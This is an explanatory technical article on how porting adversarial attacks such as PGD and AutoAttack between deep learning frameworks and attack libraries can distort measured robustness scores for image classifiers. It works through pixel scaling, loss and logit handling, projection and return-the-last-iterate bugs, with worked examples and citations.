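# Reproducing adversarial robustness results when attacks are ported between deep learning frameworks

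## What does a robustness score measure, and what does it mean to port an attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph. Changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice may cause an image classifier that recognised the original to put the altered copy in a different class. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute, traces such inputs back to 2004, when researchers demonstrated them against the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to make them. Both groups treated the search as an optimisation problem and used the gradient of an objective with respect to the input to decide how to change it.

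That gradient comes from a framework, the software that runs a neural network and computes its derivatives, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. An adversarial attack is a program that uses the framework to carry out the search. Researchers measure a model's robustness by running an attack over a test set and counting the inputs on which the attack fails. When the model runs in one framework and the attack was written for another, somebody has to rewrite or convert one of them. The result is called a port, and porting can change the count even though the trained model stays the same.

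### Threat model, norm and budget

A robustness score depends on a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and notes that a claim of robustness without one is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack).

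A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which may be class scores or only the predicted class. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. Porting is mostly a white-box problem, because a white-box attack has to get gradients from the framework. A black-box attack hardly depends on the framework, though it can still supply pixels on the wrong scale.

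In most work on images, a norm and a budget define the attacker's capabilities. The norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change across all pixels. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. With ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, each colour value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The same budget is 8 if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and it changes again if the model rescales its inputs, as many do. Conventions differ on which scale to use for ε. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025), for instance, measures it on images after preprocessing.

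### What the attack computes

With the threat model fixed, Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness as the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{X}$; $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance given by the norm; $f$ is the model; and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss on the most damaging altered image $x'$ within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which some allowed change, including no change, produces an error. One minus that share is the model's true robust accuracy.

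A zero-or-one loss has no useful gradient, so attacks maximise a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss that also serves in training. The most common method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

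where $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel at 100/255 with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, four steps bring the pixel to 108/255, a fifth would bring it to 110/255, and the projection returns it to 108/255. Many versions start from a random point within the budget and repeat the whole search from several such points.

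The formula printed in the 2017 paper takes the gradient at $x$, the original image, but the method needs it at $x^t$, the current one. Doldo and colleagues print it correctly. The error is harmless to a reader who knows the method, but a programmer who implemented the formula as printed would step in the same direction every time. After enough steps, the result would be the same as a single step of size ε with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a much weaker attack. So even for the best-known attack in the field, the published equation is not safe to port from.

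### Why the score is an upper bound

Doldo and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly and continues to classify the same way under all changes within ε. Verifying this is in general computationally intractable, they note, so people report the share of images on which a particular attack found no adversarial example. Anyone can check an adversarial example that an attack finds. But when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses. The reported figure is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack raises it further. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robustness, but in 2019 they mostly worked for networks designed with such proofs in mind.

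The inequality is guaranteed only if the attack follows the rules. A port that uses the wrong pixel scale and exceeds its declared budget will report invalid successes, so its score can fall below the true value. A lower score from a port therefore doesn't show that the attack is better until someone has checked the altered images.

In practice, the bound is looser for some evaluations than for others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than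 the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. On ImageNet, however, Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the ensemble's result.

A model's measured robustness can change even when its decisions do not. Croce and Hein showed this with a published model for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They divided the model's logits, the raw class scores it turns into probabilities, by the same positive constant. This leaves the highest logit highest, so every decision stays the same, and so does the true robustness. Before the division, the model gave the correct class a probability so close to 1 that rounding turned nearly every entry of the gradient into zero, leaving PGD without a useful gradient. After the division, rounding no longer erased the gradient, and the measured robustness dropped.

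A port that weakens an attack raises the measured robust accuracy without making the model any more robust. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images, for a clean accuracy of 90%. The original attack breaks 480 of the 900, leaving 420, so the measured robust accuracy is 42%. A port of the attack, run on the same model with the same budget, breaks only 400, leaving 500, so the measured robust accuracy is 50%. The 480 adversarial examples exist whether or not the port finds them, so true robust accuracy is at most 42%, and 50% is a valid but looser upper bound. If 30 of the port's 400 successes are images that the original attack missed, the two programs have together broken 510 images and the bound falls to 39%.

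Attack success rates need more care because authors divide by different totals. The original attack succeeds on 53.3% of the 900 images that the model classified correctly, and the port succeeds on 44.4%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, divides by the whole data set and counts images that the model already got wrong as successes. Under that convention the rates are 58% and 50%, and success rate and robust accuracy always add up to 100%. Comparing the original's 53.3% with the port's 50% mixes the two conventions and gives a gap of about three points, although the port succeeded on 80 fewer images.

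Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error instead of working within a fixed budget, and their users report the typical size of that change, called the distance. A weak attack of this kind also makes the model look more robust than it is, because it finds larger distances than necessary.

Robust accuracy is also an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that a robust accuracy of 90% at ε = 4/255 does not show how the model behaves on the samples that are easiest to attack. An attack and its port can therefore produce the same percentage while breaking different images, so matching totals are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem.

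### Four operations that people call porting

Four rather different jobs can bring an attack and a model from different frameworks together.

| Operation | Attack code | Trained weights | Software computing the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the attack for the model's framework | new | same | same |
| Convert the model to the attack's framework | same | same, if copied correctly | new |
| Retrain the model from its recipe in the attack's framework | same | new | new |
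| Call a library that supports several frameworks | the library's version | same | same, reached through the library's wrapper |

When an attack is rewritten, the model's own framework still computes the gradient, which is the difficult part. The new code only adds steps, takes signs and clips values. If the score then changes by more than a handful of images, the programmer probably wrote the loss, step size, random start or stopping rule differently, and the change shouldn't be attributed to a difference between PyTorch and TensorFlow.

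Converting the model instead keeps the attack fixed but may change the preprocessing, the definition of a layer or the rounding, and the gradients with them. If the converted model gives different outputs, it is a slightly different function, and its true robustness may have changed as well as its measured robustness.

Retraining produces a model with different weights, so a change in the score may reflect a real difference in robustness between the models and can't be used to compare the attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, since comparisons against a different one may not match the paper. They also report that, when models were not released, the team re-examining a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times longer reimplementing the defences than attacking them.

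When a library supports several frameworks, its developers have already done the porting for the user, but libraries handle it differently. Since 2020, the attack library Foolbox has used one body of code for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacks are written against an intermediate layer, EagerPy, which passes each operation to whichever framework the model uses. CleverHans has a separate directory of attack code for each framework, so an attack that it offers in both JAX and PyTorch has two implementations. In either case, the library's settings and its wrapper around the model can differ from what the attack's inventors used.

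None of these operations isolates the effect of the framework itself. Isolating it would require running the same attack code on the same weights in two frameworks, for instance by using Foolbox on a model and its converted copy. Even then, an error in the conversion could be mistaken for an effect of the framework.

### Why shared libraries arose

Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) introduced one of the first attack libraries in *cleverhans v0.1*. They warned that a good score may mean either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack, so benchmarks built on everyone's private code are not comparable. To fix this, they provided a standard reference implementation. They also said that high accuracy obtained with the library would correspond to a robust model, which was too strong a claim. The first release described only one attack, FGSM, and Carlini and colleagues later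 noted that many defences stop FGSM almost perfectly, some of them only because they spoil the gradient near the image. A shared implementation makes scores comparable, but how closely they bound a model's true robustness still depends on the attack.

CleverHans at first served TensorFlow users. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, complained that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to one framework, and that implementations of the same attack "often differ in many details". The first Foolbox accordingly connected to six frameworks. It asked each for predictions and gradients through a common interface and ran the attack itself outside them, which was slow. For the 2020 version the developers rewrote every attack from scratch, partly so that inventors of new attacks would no longer have to choose between supporting one framework and writing the same thing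 several times. (The rewritten attacks are, of course, ports of the old ones.)

CleverHans had set out to remove variation between attack implementations, but other libraries followed, and implementations then varied between libraries. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that versions of the same attack can give significantly different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code.

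### Rerunning code and reproducing a result

Rerunning the same code, which a library makes easy, is a weaker test than it may seem. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), calls a result reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the authors' own materials, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials developed completely independently. Older papers may use the opposite definitions, because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words. In everyday usage, people say "reproduce" for both. An attack port usually falls between the two categories, because it combines the authors' trained weights with new attack code, often written by a programmer who has read the old code closely.

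Rerunning a program can confirm that its authors reported their numbers correctly, but it also repeats any mistake in the program. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in applying them. In the example above, a second laboratory that reran the port would get about 50% again and might take the agreement as confirmation. It would have to run the original attack on the same weights to find the 80 missing images.

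## How can rewriting an attack change its strength?

PGD is a short program. Without its options it takes about ten lines, and a programmer who moves it to another framework has a decision to make on nearly every one of them. In outline:

```
delta = random change within the budget
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    scores = model(x + delta)
    loss   = L(scores, y)
    g      = gradient of loss with respect to the image
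    delta  = delta + alpha * sign(g)
    delta  = clip delta to [-eps, eps]
    delta  = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
return x + delta
```

The current PGD code in Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, follows this order. A rewrite can weaken the attack's search, strengthen it within the threat model, or let the attack make changes that the threat model forbids.

| Step | Change in the rewrite | Effect |
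|---|---|---|
| Input scaling | ε for 0–1 pixels used on standardised inputs | weakens |
| Input scaling | ε for 0–255 pixels used on 0–1 pixels | breaks the threat model |
| Random start | no random start, or the same noise at every restart | usually weakens a little |
| Loss | wrong sign | makes the model more confident instead of less |
| Loss | probabilities clipped before the logarithm | weakens, sometimes completely |
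| Batch reduction | batch average combined with a raw-gradient step | weakens, more so for large batches |
| Step | no sign function, same α | usually weakens |
| Step | more steps or a better α | strengthens within the rules |
| Projection | distance taken from the previous image, not the original | breaks the threat model |
| Clipping | no limit to valid pixel values | breaks the threat model |
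| Stopping rule | whole batch stops at the first success | weakens |
| Restarts | only the last restart counts | weakens |
| Returned image | last iterate instead of the best one | weakens |

### Pixel scale and starting point

Most image classifiers work on standardised inputs. Before the first layer, some code subtracts the mean of each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation σ. If the attack runs on the numbers after that division, ε has changed its unit. With σ = 0.25,

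$$\Delta_{\text{pixel}} = \sigma\,\Delta_{\text{standardised}} = 0.25 \times \tfrac{8}{255} = \tfrac{2}{255}$$

so an attack with a declared budget of 8/255 really gets a quarter of it. The CIFAR-10 model in SecML-Torch's *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking*, a tutorial for another PyTorch attack library, has standard deviations of about 0.20. There the true budget would be 1.6/255.

The same mistake can also make the attack violate the threat model. In the tutorial's red channel, with mean 0.4914 and standard deviation 0.2023, standardisation turns a black value of 0 into −2.43. Attack code that then clips everything to the range from 0 to 1 raises −2.43 to 0, which represents the channel's mean. This changes the original pixel value from 0 to 125/255, a change of 125 steps when the budget allows 8. Since some pixels barely change while others far exceed the budget, the score can rise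 or fall.

The remedy is to run the attack on unstandardised pixels and make standardisation part of the model. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, asks users to scale all images to [0, 1] and add a normalisation layer to the model. In the SecML-Torch tutorial, the model wrapper handles standardisation.

ε also has different meanings in different libraries. HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide to an IBM attack library, tells users to specify a pixel range of 0–1 or 0–255 to match their data. In *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method*, source code from the deep learning framework MindSpore, `eps` is a proportion of the data range, so 8/255 is right on either scale. An 8 copied from a script for 0–255 pixels would allow changes of eight times the whole range. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents an older version of the library, `epsilon`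 was a limit only if binary search was off. Otherwise, it was a starting value that the program adapted, so a script that passed 8/255 and counted every success might have included images outside the budget.

Porting an attack can also change its random start. Torchattacks starts PGD by adding uniform noise between −ε and ε to each pixel and clipping the result to valid values. In the older TensorFlow version of CleverHans, one class ran both PGD, which used the random start, and the earlier Basic Iterative Method, which did not. A programmer who overlooks the random-start setting gets a different attack under the name PGD.

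The starting point matters most when an attack takes few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked a network trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights), limiting each attack to five gradient computations. Ordinary PGD left 7.11% of images correctly classified. When they used two of the five computations to choose a starting point where the gradient changes quickly, the figure fell to 4.82% with one method and 3.60% with another.

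### Logits, probabilities and vanishing gradients

The next line computes the loss, and the label it uses can differ between versions. If the caller supplies no label, CleverHans's PyTorch code uses the model's predicted class, as shown in IRT SystemX's copy of *projected_gradient_descent.py*. If the model already misclassifies an image, the attack then pushes the image away from the wrong class, perhaps into the right one. These accidental corrections raise the robust accuracy if the evaluator counts correct answers over the whole test set. A port can also get the sign wrong, because an untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class.

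Subtler trouble comes from the difference between logits and probabilities. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for its probability; the function that turns the one into the other is the softmax. The cross-entropy loss has two forms that are equal on paper:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function takes logits, and Torchattacks passes it logits. Keras, which is commonly used with TensorFlow, has traditionally taken probabilities unless the caller sets `from_logits=True`. A loss computed from probabilities must avoid log 0, usually by clipping the probabilities to between 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷. Defaults and internal shortcuts change between releases, so a programmer should check both in the installed versions.

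If a two-class classifier assigns a logit of 20 to the correct class and 0 to the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. To change the decision, the attack has to use the gradient to raise the wrong class's logit.

| Model returns | Loss is written for | Gradient for the wrong class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| logits | logits | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| probabilities | probabilities, with clipping | 0 |
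| logits | probabilities, with clipping | 0 |
| probabilities | logits | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

PGD can use a gradient as small as 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ because it keeps only the sign. But if the loss clips probabilities at 1 − 10⁻⁷, the correct class's probability here exceeds that limit, and the clipped value stays constant as the image changes. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. This happens at any margin above about 16, even when the model outputs the probabilities the loss expects, and it raises no error. Passing logits to a loss that expects probabilities also fails, because clipping turns a logit of 20 into a number just below 1.

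Passing probabilities to a loss that expects logits is less harmful, at least here. The code applies the softmax twice, which roughly halves the gradient but doesn't change its sign. The usage example in MindSpore's attack documentation does this. The error is easy to spot because, with ten classes, the loss never rises above 2.46 or falls below 1.46, even for a fully confident correct prediction.

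A margin of 20 is not unusual. Lee and Chandrakasan found that many images on which the one-step attack FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸, which with two classes means a margin above 18. They attacked the surviving images again, computing the loss for the second most likely class, and gave the ordinary attacks as many extra random starts for a fair comparison. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, accuracy fell from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM. The networks were ordinarily trained, and the evaluation ran entirely in PyTorch, so porting did not cause the weakness, but a port that clips probabilities makes it worse.

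The largest measured effect comes from defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's outputs extremely confident. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021; final version at NeurIPS 2022), PGD left a distilled classifier of handwritten digits with 95% robust accuracy on 100 images. Changing the attack to use the logits instead of the softmax outputs reduced this to 1%.

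### Cross-entropy against the difference of logits ratio

Choosing another loss avoids the dependence on logit size. AutoAttack runs its APGD component with cross-entropy and also with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein define as

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits of all. The numerator is the strongest rival's lead over the correct class. For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it turns positive only when the model errs. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant cancels out. With logits of 20, 0 and −5, DLR is −20/25 = −0.8, and it remains −0.8 if the logits are ten times larger. Cross-entropy meanwhile drops from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

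The choice between cross-entropy and DLR loss hardly matters on a model with moderate logits. Croce and Hein ran APGD on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues and measured a robust accuracy of 44.75% with cross-entropy and 46.03% with DLR, so cross-entropy was slightly stronger. DLR was much stronger on the overconfident model whose logits they had rescaled, where robust accuracy was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 44.50% with DLR. A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues scored 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. The comparison favours DLR a little because it had five restarts and cross-entropy had a single run, but restarts can't account for gaps of 35 and 89 points. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries nine wrong classes in turn and reduces the Mądry model's robust accuracy to 44.28%.

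DLR can also fail where cross-entropy works. Pintor and colleagues attacked a classifier with an extra class for rejecting suspicious inputs, and APGD left 2% robust accuracy with cross-entropy but 20% with DLR. Far from the training data, the classifier gave all classes nearly the same score, so the denominator of DLR became extremely small and the loss saturated. On a second defence, which detects adversarial inputs, robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. An unreported change from one loss to the other in a port may therefore raise or lower the measured robust accuracy, and by a lot on unusual models.

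Porting the formula can also cause problems. It needs at least three classes, and the targeted form needs four. It also needs logits as input. If the model returns probabilities, the softmax has already pushed the other classes' scores towards zero, and the gradient again shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

### From the gradient to the step

Frameworks compute gradients for a whole batch of images at once, and loss functions commonly return the average over the batch. Averaging over 128 images divides each image's gradient by 128. Taking the sign of the gradient removes that factor, and so does dividing each image's gradient by its own length, as ℓ2 attacks normally do. But if the code steps along the raw gradient, its steps are 128 times too short. They also depend on the batch size, so images in a smaller last batch get larger steps. If the code instead divides by the length of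 the whole batch's gradient, images with small gradients hardly change.

A rewrite can easily omit the sign function that normalises the gradient. A GitHub user reported that CleverHans's PGD seemed never to normalise the gradient, contrary to Mądry and colleagues' description, but added that they might have missed a function call. CleverHans's main loop calls its fast gradient method at every step, and that method normalises the gradient. Anyone who ports only the main loop and replaces the call with a plain gradient step will leave out the normalisation.

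How much an attack weakens when it steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign depends on the step size. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compared the two on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. After one step, robust accuracy was 58.74% with the raw gradient and 65.51% with the sign. After seven steps, the sign attack was stronger, leaving 43.19% against 44.54% for the raw gradient. The raw version started from the original image and the sign version from a random point, which may explain part of the early difference. Even so, a raw-gradient attack can be effective with a suitable step size.

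Using the raw gradient instead of its sign weakens an attack when the programmer keeps a step size α meant for the sign function. If a pixel's gradient is 10⁻⁴ and α is 2/255, the raw step moves the pixel by less than a millionth of its range. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the original evaluation of the adversarial-input detector mentioned above. That evaluation took 50 raw steps and measured 77% robust accuracy. With the sign function restored and 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

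Other norms need other steps, as the GitHub proposal *FGM and PGD: fix L1 and extend to Lp* shows for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that supports several frameworks. Its author, Élie Goudout, gives the best step direction for gradient $g$ under an ℓp budget as

$$d = \left(\frac{|g|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q/p}\operatorname{sgn}(g), \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For ℓ∞ the best step is the sign of the gradient, and for ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its length. For ℓ1, which adds up the changes to all pixels, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. ART had spread the step over all pixels in proportion to their gradients. With two pixels, gradients of 3 and 1 and a total step of 1, spreading the step raises the loss by about 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, while the best step raises it by about 3. When Goudout corrected the code, an existing test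 failed, and he attributed this to an expected value left over from the old behaviour.

An attack's step size and number of steps must be chosen together to suit the perturbation budget ε. Torchattacks takes ten steps of 2/255 by default, enough to travel 20/255. If a user raises ε to 32/255 and changes nothing else, the attack can't reach the edge of the budget from the original image. Foolbox sets the ℓ2 step size to 0.025ε and takes 50 steps, enough to travel 1.25ε. Copying that step size rule into a ten-step loop limits the distance to 0.25ε.

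APGD avoids some of this by adjusting its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at set checkpoints if progress has stalled. With cross-entropy, Croce and Hein found it stronger than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models, but Doldo and colleagues report that it is often weaker than fixed-step PGD. Its behaviour also depends on the total number of steps. AutoAttack runs it for 100 steps, while Torchattacks defaults to 10. By Croce and Hein's formula, the first checkpoints in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41 and 57. In a ten-step run they fall at steps 3 and 5 and then after every step, so the attack has little time to explore before it can start shrinking its steps.

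### Projection and clipping

If a rewritten attack measures distance from the previous iterate instead of the original image, the projection does nothing, because a single step is always shorter than ε. Ten steps of 2/255 may then move a pixel by 20/255 when the declared budget is 8/255. If the rewrite omits the final clip to valid pixel values, the attack can use colours darker than black or brighter than white, and the resulting successes don't correspond to any real image.

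A faulty projection can also weaken the attack. MindSpore's function for the ℓ∞ norm returns ε times the sign of the change instead of clipping it, so it pushes every altered pixel to the edge of the budget. In a loop that continues from the projected image, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the first step might add 2/255 to a pixel, which the function turns into 8/255. If the next gradient points the other way, the change falls to 6/255, which is still positive, and the function returns it to 8/255. As long as α is smaller than ε, no pixel can switch direction, so every step after the first has no effect and the result equals that of FGSM. A check on distances would not detect the fault, because all the altered images stay within the budget.

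For norms other than ℓ∞, some libraries use an approximate projection. Goudout calls ART's method "suboptimal" but proposes keeping it as the default, because finding the nearest allowed point for a general ℓp norm requires a separate iterative search. The approximate projection keeps the image within the perturbation budget but may move it to a point less useful for the attack.

### Stopping rules and restarts

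An attack that stops too soon misses adversarial examples, and the number of steps can change which of two models looks more robust. Under five-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Lee and Chandrakasan's network with excessive weight decay had a robust accuracy of 7.11%, while a network without any weight decay had 0.12%. With 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1% and its advantage disappeared. Pintor and colleagues obtained a robust accuracy of 48% when they repeated the ten-step evaluation of a defence built from several networks, and 0% when they used 100 steps.

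Stopping an attack early saves time and need not weaken it. Older versions of Foolbox had an option, `return_early`, that ended a run as soon as it found an adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues stop PGD when it begins to cycle, because with a fixed step and a deterministic model, a search that returns to an earlier image will only repeat itself. It is easy to make a mistake when rewriting such a rule for batches. If the loop ends once *any* image in a batch of 128 is misclassified, instead of once *all* of them are, one easy image cuts the search short for the other 127.

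An attack with restarts also has to combine the results of its runs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses three restarts and selects the worst case for each image, and SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles* likewise keeps the strongest adversarial example for each. Suppose three restarts break 400 images each, but together they break 430. A port that averages the restarts or keeps only the last reports 400 instead of 430, and so does a port that resets the random seed inside the loop, because it runs the same search three times. On well-behaved models the difference is small, since Doldo and colleagues found that restarts bring only marginal gains.

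### Which image the attack returns

The PGD formula defines how to get from one image to the next but not which image to return, and most programmers return the last. For example, suppose an attack can change a single pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, with a step size of 5, and the correct class leads its rival by |δ − 6| − 1.5, where δ is the change to the pixel. The model misclassifies the image when δ is between 4.5 and 7.5, and the gradient always points towards 6.

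| Step | Change δ | Lead of the correct class | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | right |
| 1 | 5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 2 | 8 (10 before projection) | 0.5 | right |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | right |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | right |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | right |

The attack succeeds immediately, then keeps stepping back and forth over the region where the model errs without landing in it again. A program that returns the last iterate therefore reports failure whether it runs for two steps, five or a thousand.

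Pintor and colleagues call this failure F3, "Implementation Errors", and define it as returning the last sample of the attack's path even when it is not adversarial, which discards any adversarial examples found earlier. They found it in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They also apply the label to AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This substitution matters when someone makes the images on one model and tests them on another, such as a copy converted to a second framework, because an image that narrowly failed against the first model might have fooled the second. It makes no difference when AutoAttack is scored on the model it attacked.

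Pintor and colleagues did not report how much F3 changes the score on its own. They re-evaluated two defences, but they combined returning the best image with two other repairs, averaging the gradient over many nearby points and taking more steps. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9% for k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so gives the loss many small jumps. It fell from 32% to 0% for a defence that transforms its input at random.

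Their count of silent successes, images for which the attack's path contained an adversarial example but the last iterate was not one, gives a rough idea of how much returning the best iterate matters. Silent successes made up 23% of the samples for k-winners-take-all, so with 100 test images, returning the best iterate would by itself have cut robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. For the randomised defence, the share was 33%, which exceeds its robust accuracy of 32%. This is possible only because the defence's predictions for the same image vary between runs, so the effect can't be estimated by subtraction there.

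SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* attacks a k-winners-take-all model with Foolbox's PGD and with SecML-Torch's own version, which keeps the best iterate. Both attacks use the same budget, step size and number of steps, without a random start. Robust accuracy is 100% with Foolbox and 60% with SecML-Torch. The test used five images, so the gap is two images, and the two programs may differ in other details.

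F3 seems to matter little on models with a smooth loss. Pintor and colleagues recorded no silent successes for an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%). F3 inflates the scores of defences that make the loss noisy, which are also the most likely to look robust when they are not.

The published PGD code in Torchattacks still returns the image from the final step, even if an earlier one was better. The PGD code in Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, does the same, and the SecML-Torch tutorial describes Foolbox's version as having the same limitation. Users of any library can check for this by reading the last lines of the attack loop, or they can avoid the problem by wrapping the attack in a function that records the best image seen, as Pintor and colleagues propose. The benchmark AttackBench does this for every attack it tests, so differences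 between implementations there must have other causes.

An attack that keeps the iterate with the highest loss can discard one that fools the model. Suppose one iterate gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the first class is correct, and another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The model classifies the first iterate correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92, and the second incorrectly, with a cross-entropy of 0.80, so the attack keeps the first and loses the success. APGD's published pseudocode returns the point with the highest loss, so a literal port that uses cross-entropy could lose successes this way. The program should give priority to images that fool the model and compare losses only among those.

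### How one flaw reaches several frameworks

In Foolbox, F3 comes from a single return statement in code shared by its NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX users, so one correction would fix it for all of them. CleverHans has a separate PGD file for each of its three frameworks, and ART has one each for NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Pintor and colleagues found the flaw in all six files, so CleverHans and ART would each need three corrections.

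The robustness package from IRT SystemX, a French research institute, includes a copy of CleverHans's PyTorch file among its dependencies, and the loop in that copy also returns the last iterate. A later correction in CleverHans would not reach the package unless somebody updated the copy.

Because the flaw is in the code's logic, it has the same effect in every framework. A programmer who compares CleverHans's JAX and PyTorch attacks on equivalent models could see them agree on every image and still not notice that both had found adversarial examples and discarded them.

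## What changes when a model is moved to another framework?

A trained model consists of weights and a program that applies them. The weights are only numbers, so they are easy to copy to another framework. But the program then has to use the new framework's versions of operations such as convolution, padding and normalisation, which differ in small ways from the originals. The ported model can therefore compute a different function even when every weight is copied exactly.

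Some people rewrite the network by hand in the new framework and load the old weights into it. Others use a converter, often one that goes through ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common file format for models from different frameworks. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) lists several other tools, such as MMdnn and Nobuco, and mentions concerns that converted models behave differently from their sources. Some conversion failures are harder to notice than a crash. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on deploying PyTorch projects, warns that a conversion can build successfully and still output only zeros or mix up the order of its tensors.

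### From the image file to the first layer

Differences can start before the model runs. Two JPEG decoders may turn the same file into slightly different pixel values, and resizing can cause much larger differences. When a program shrinks an image, it can blend all the original pixels around each new one (antialiasing) or interpolate only between the nearest few. Pillow, the image library used in many PyTorch pipelines, antialiases, while TensorFlow's `tf.image.resize` does so only if that option is turned on.

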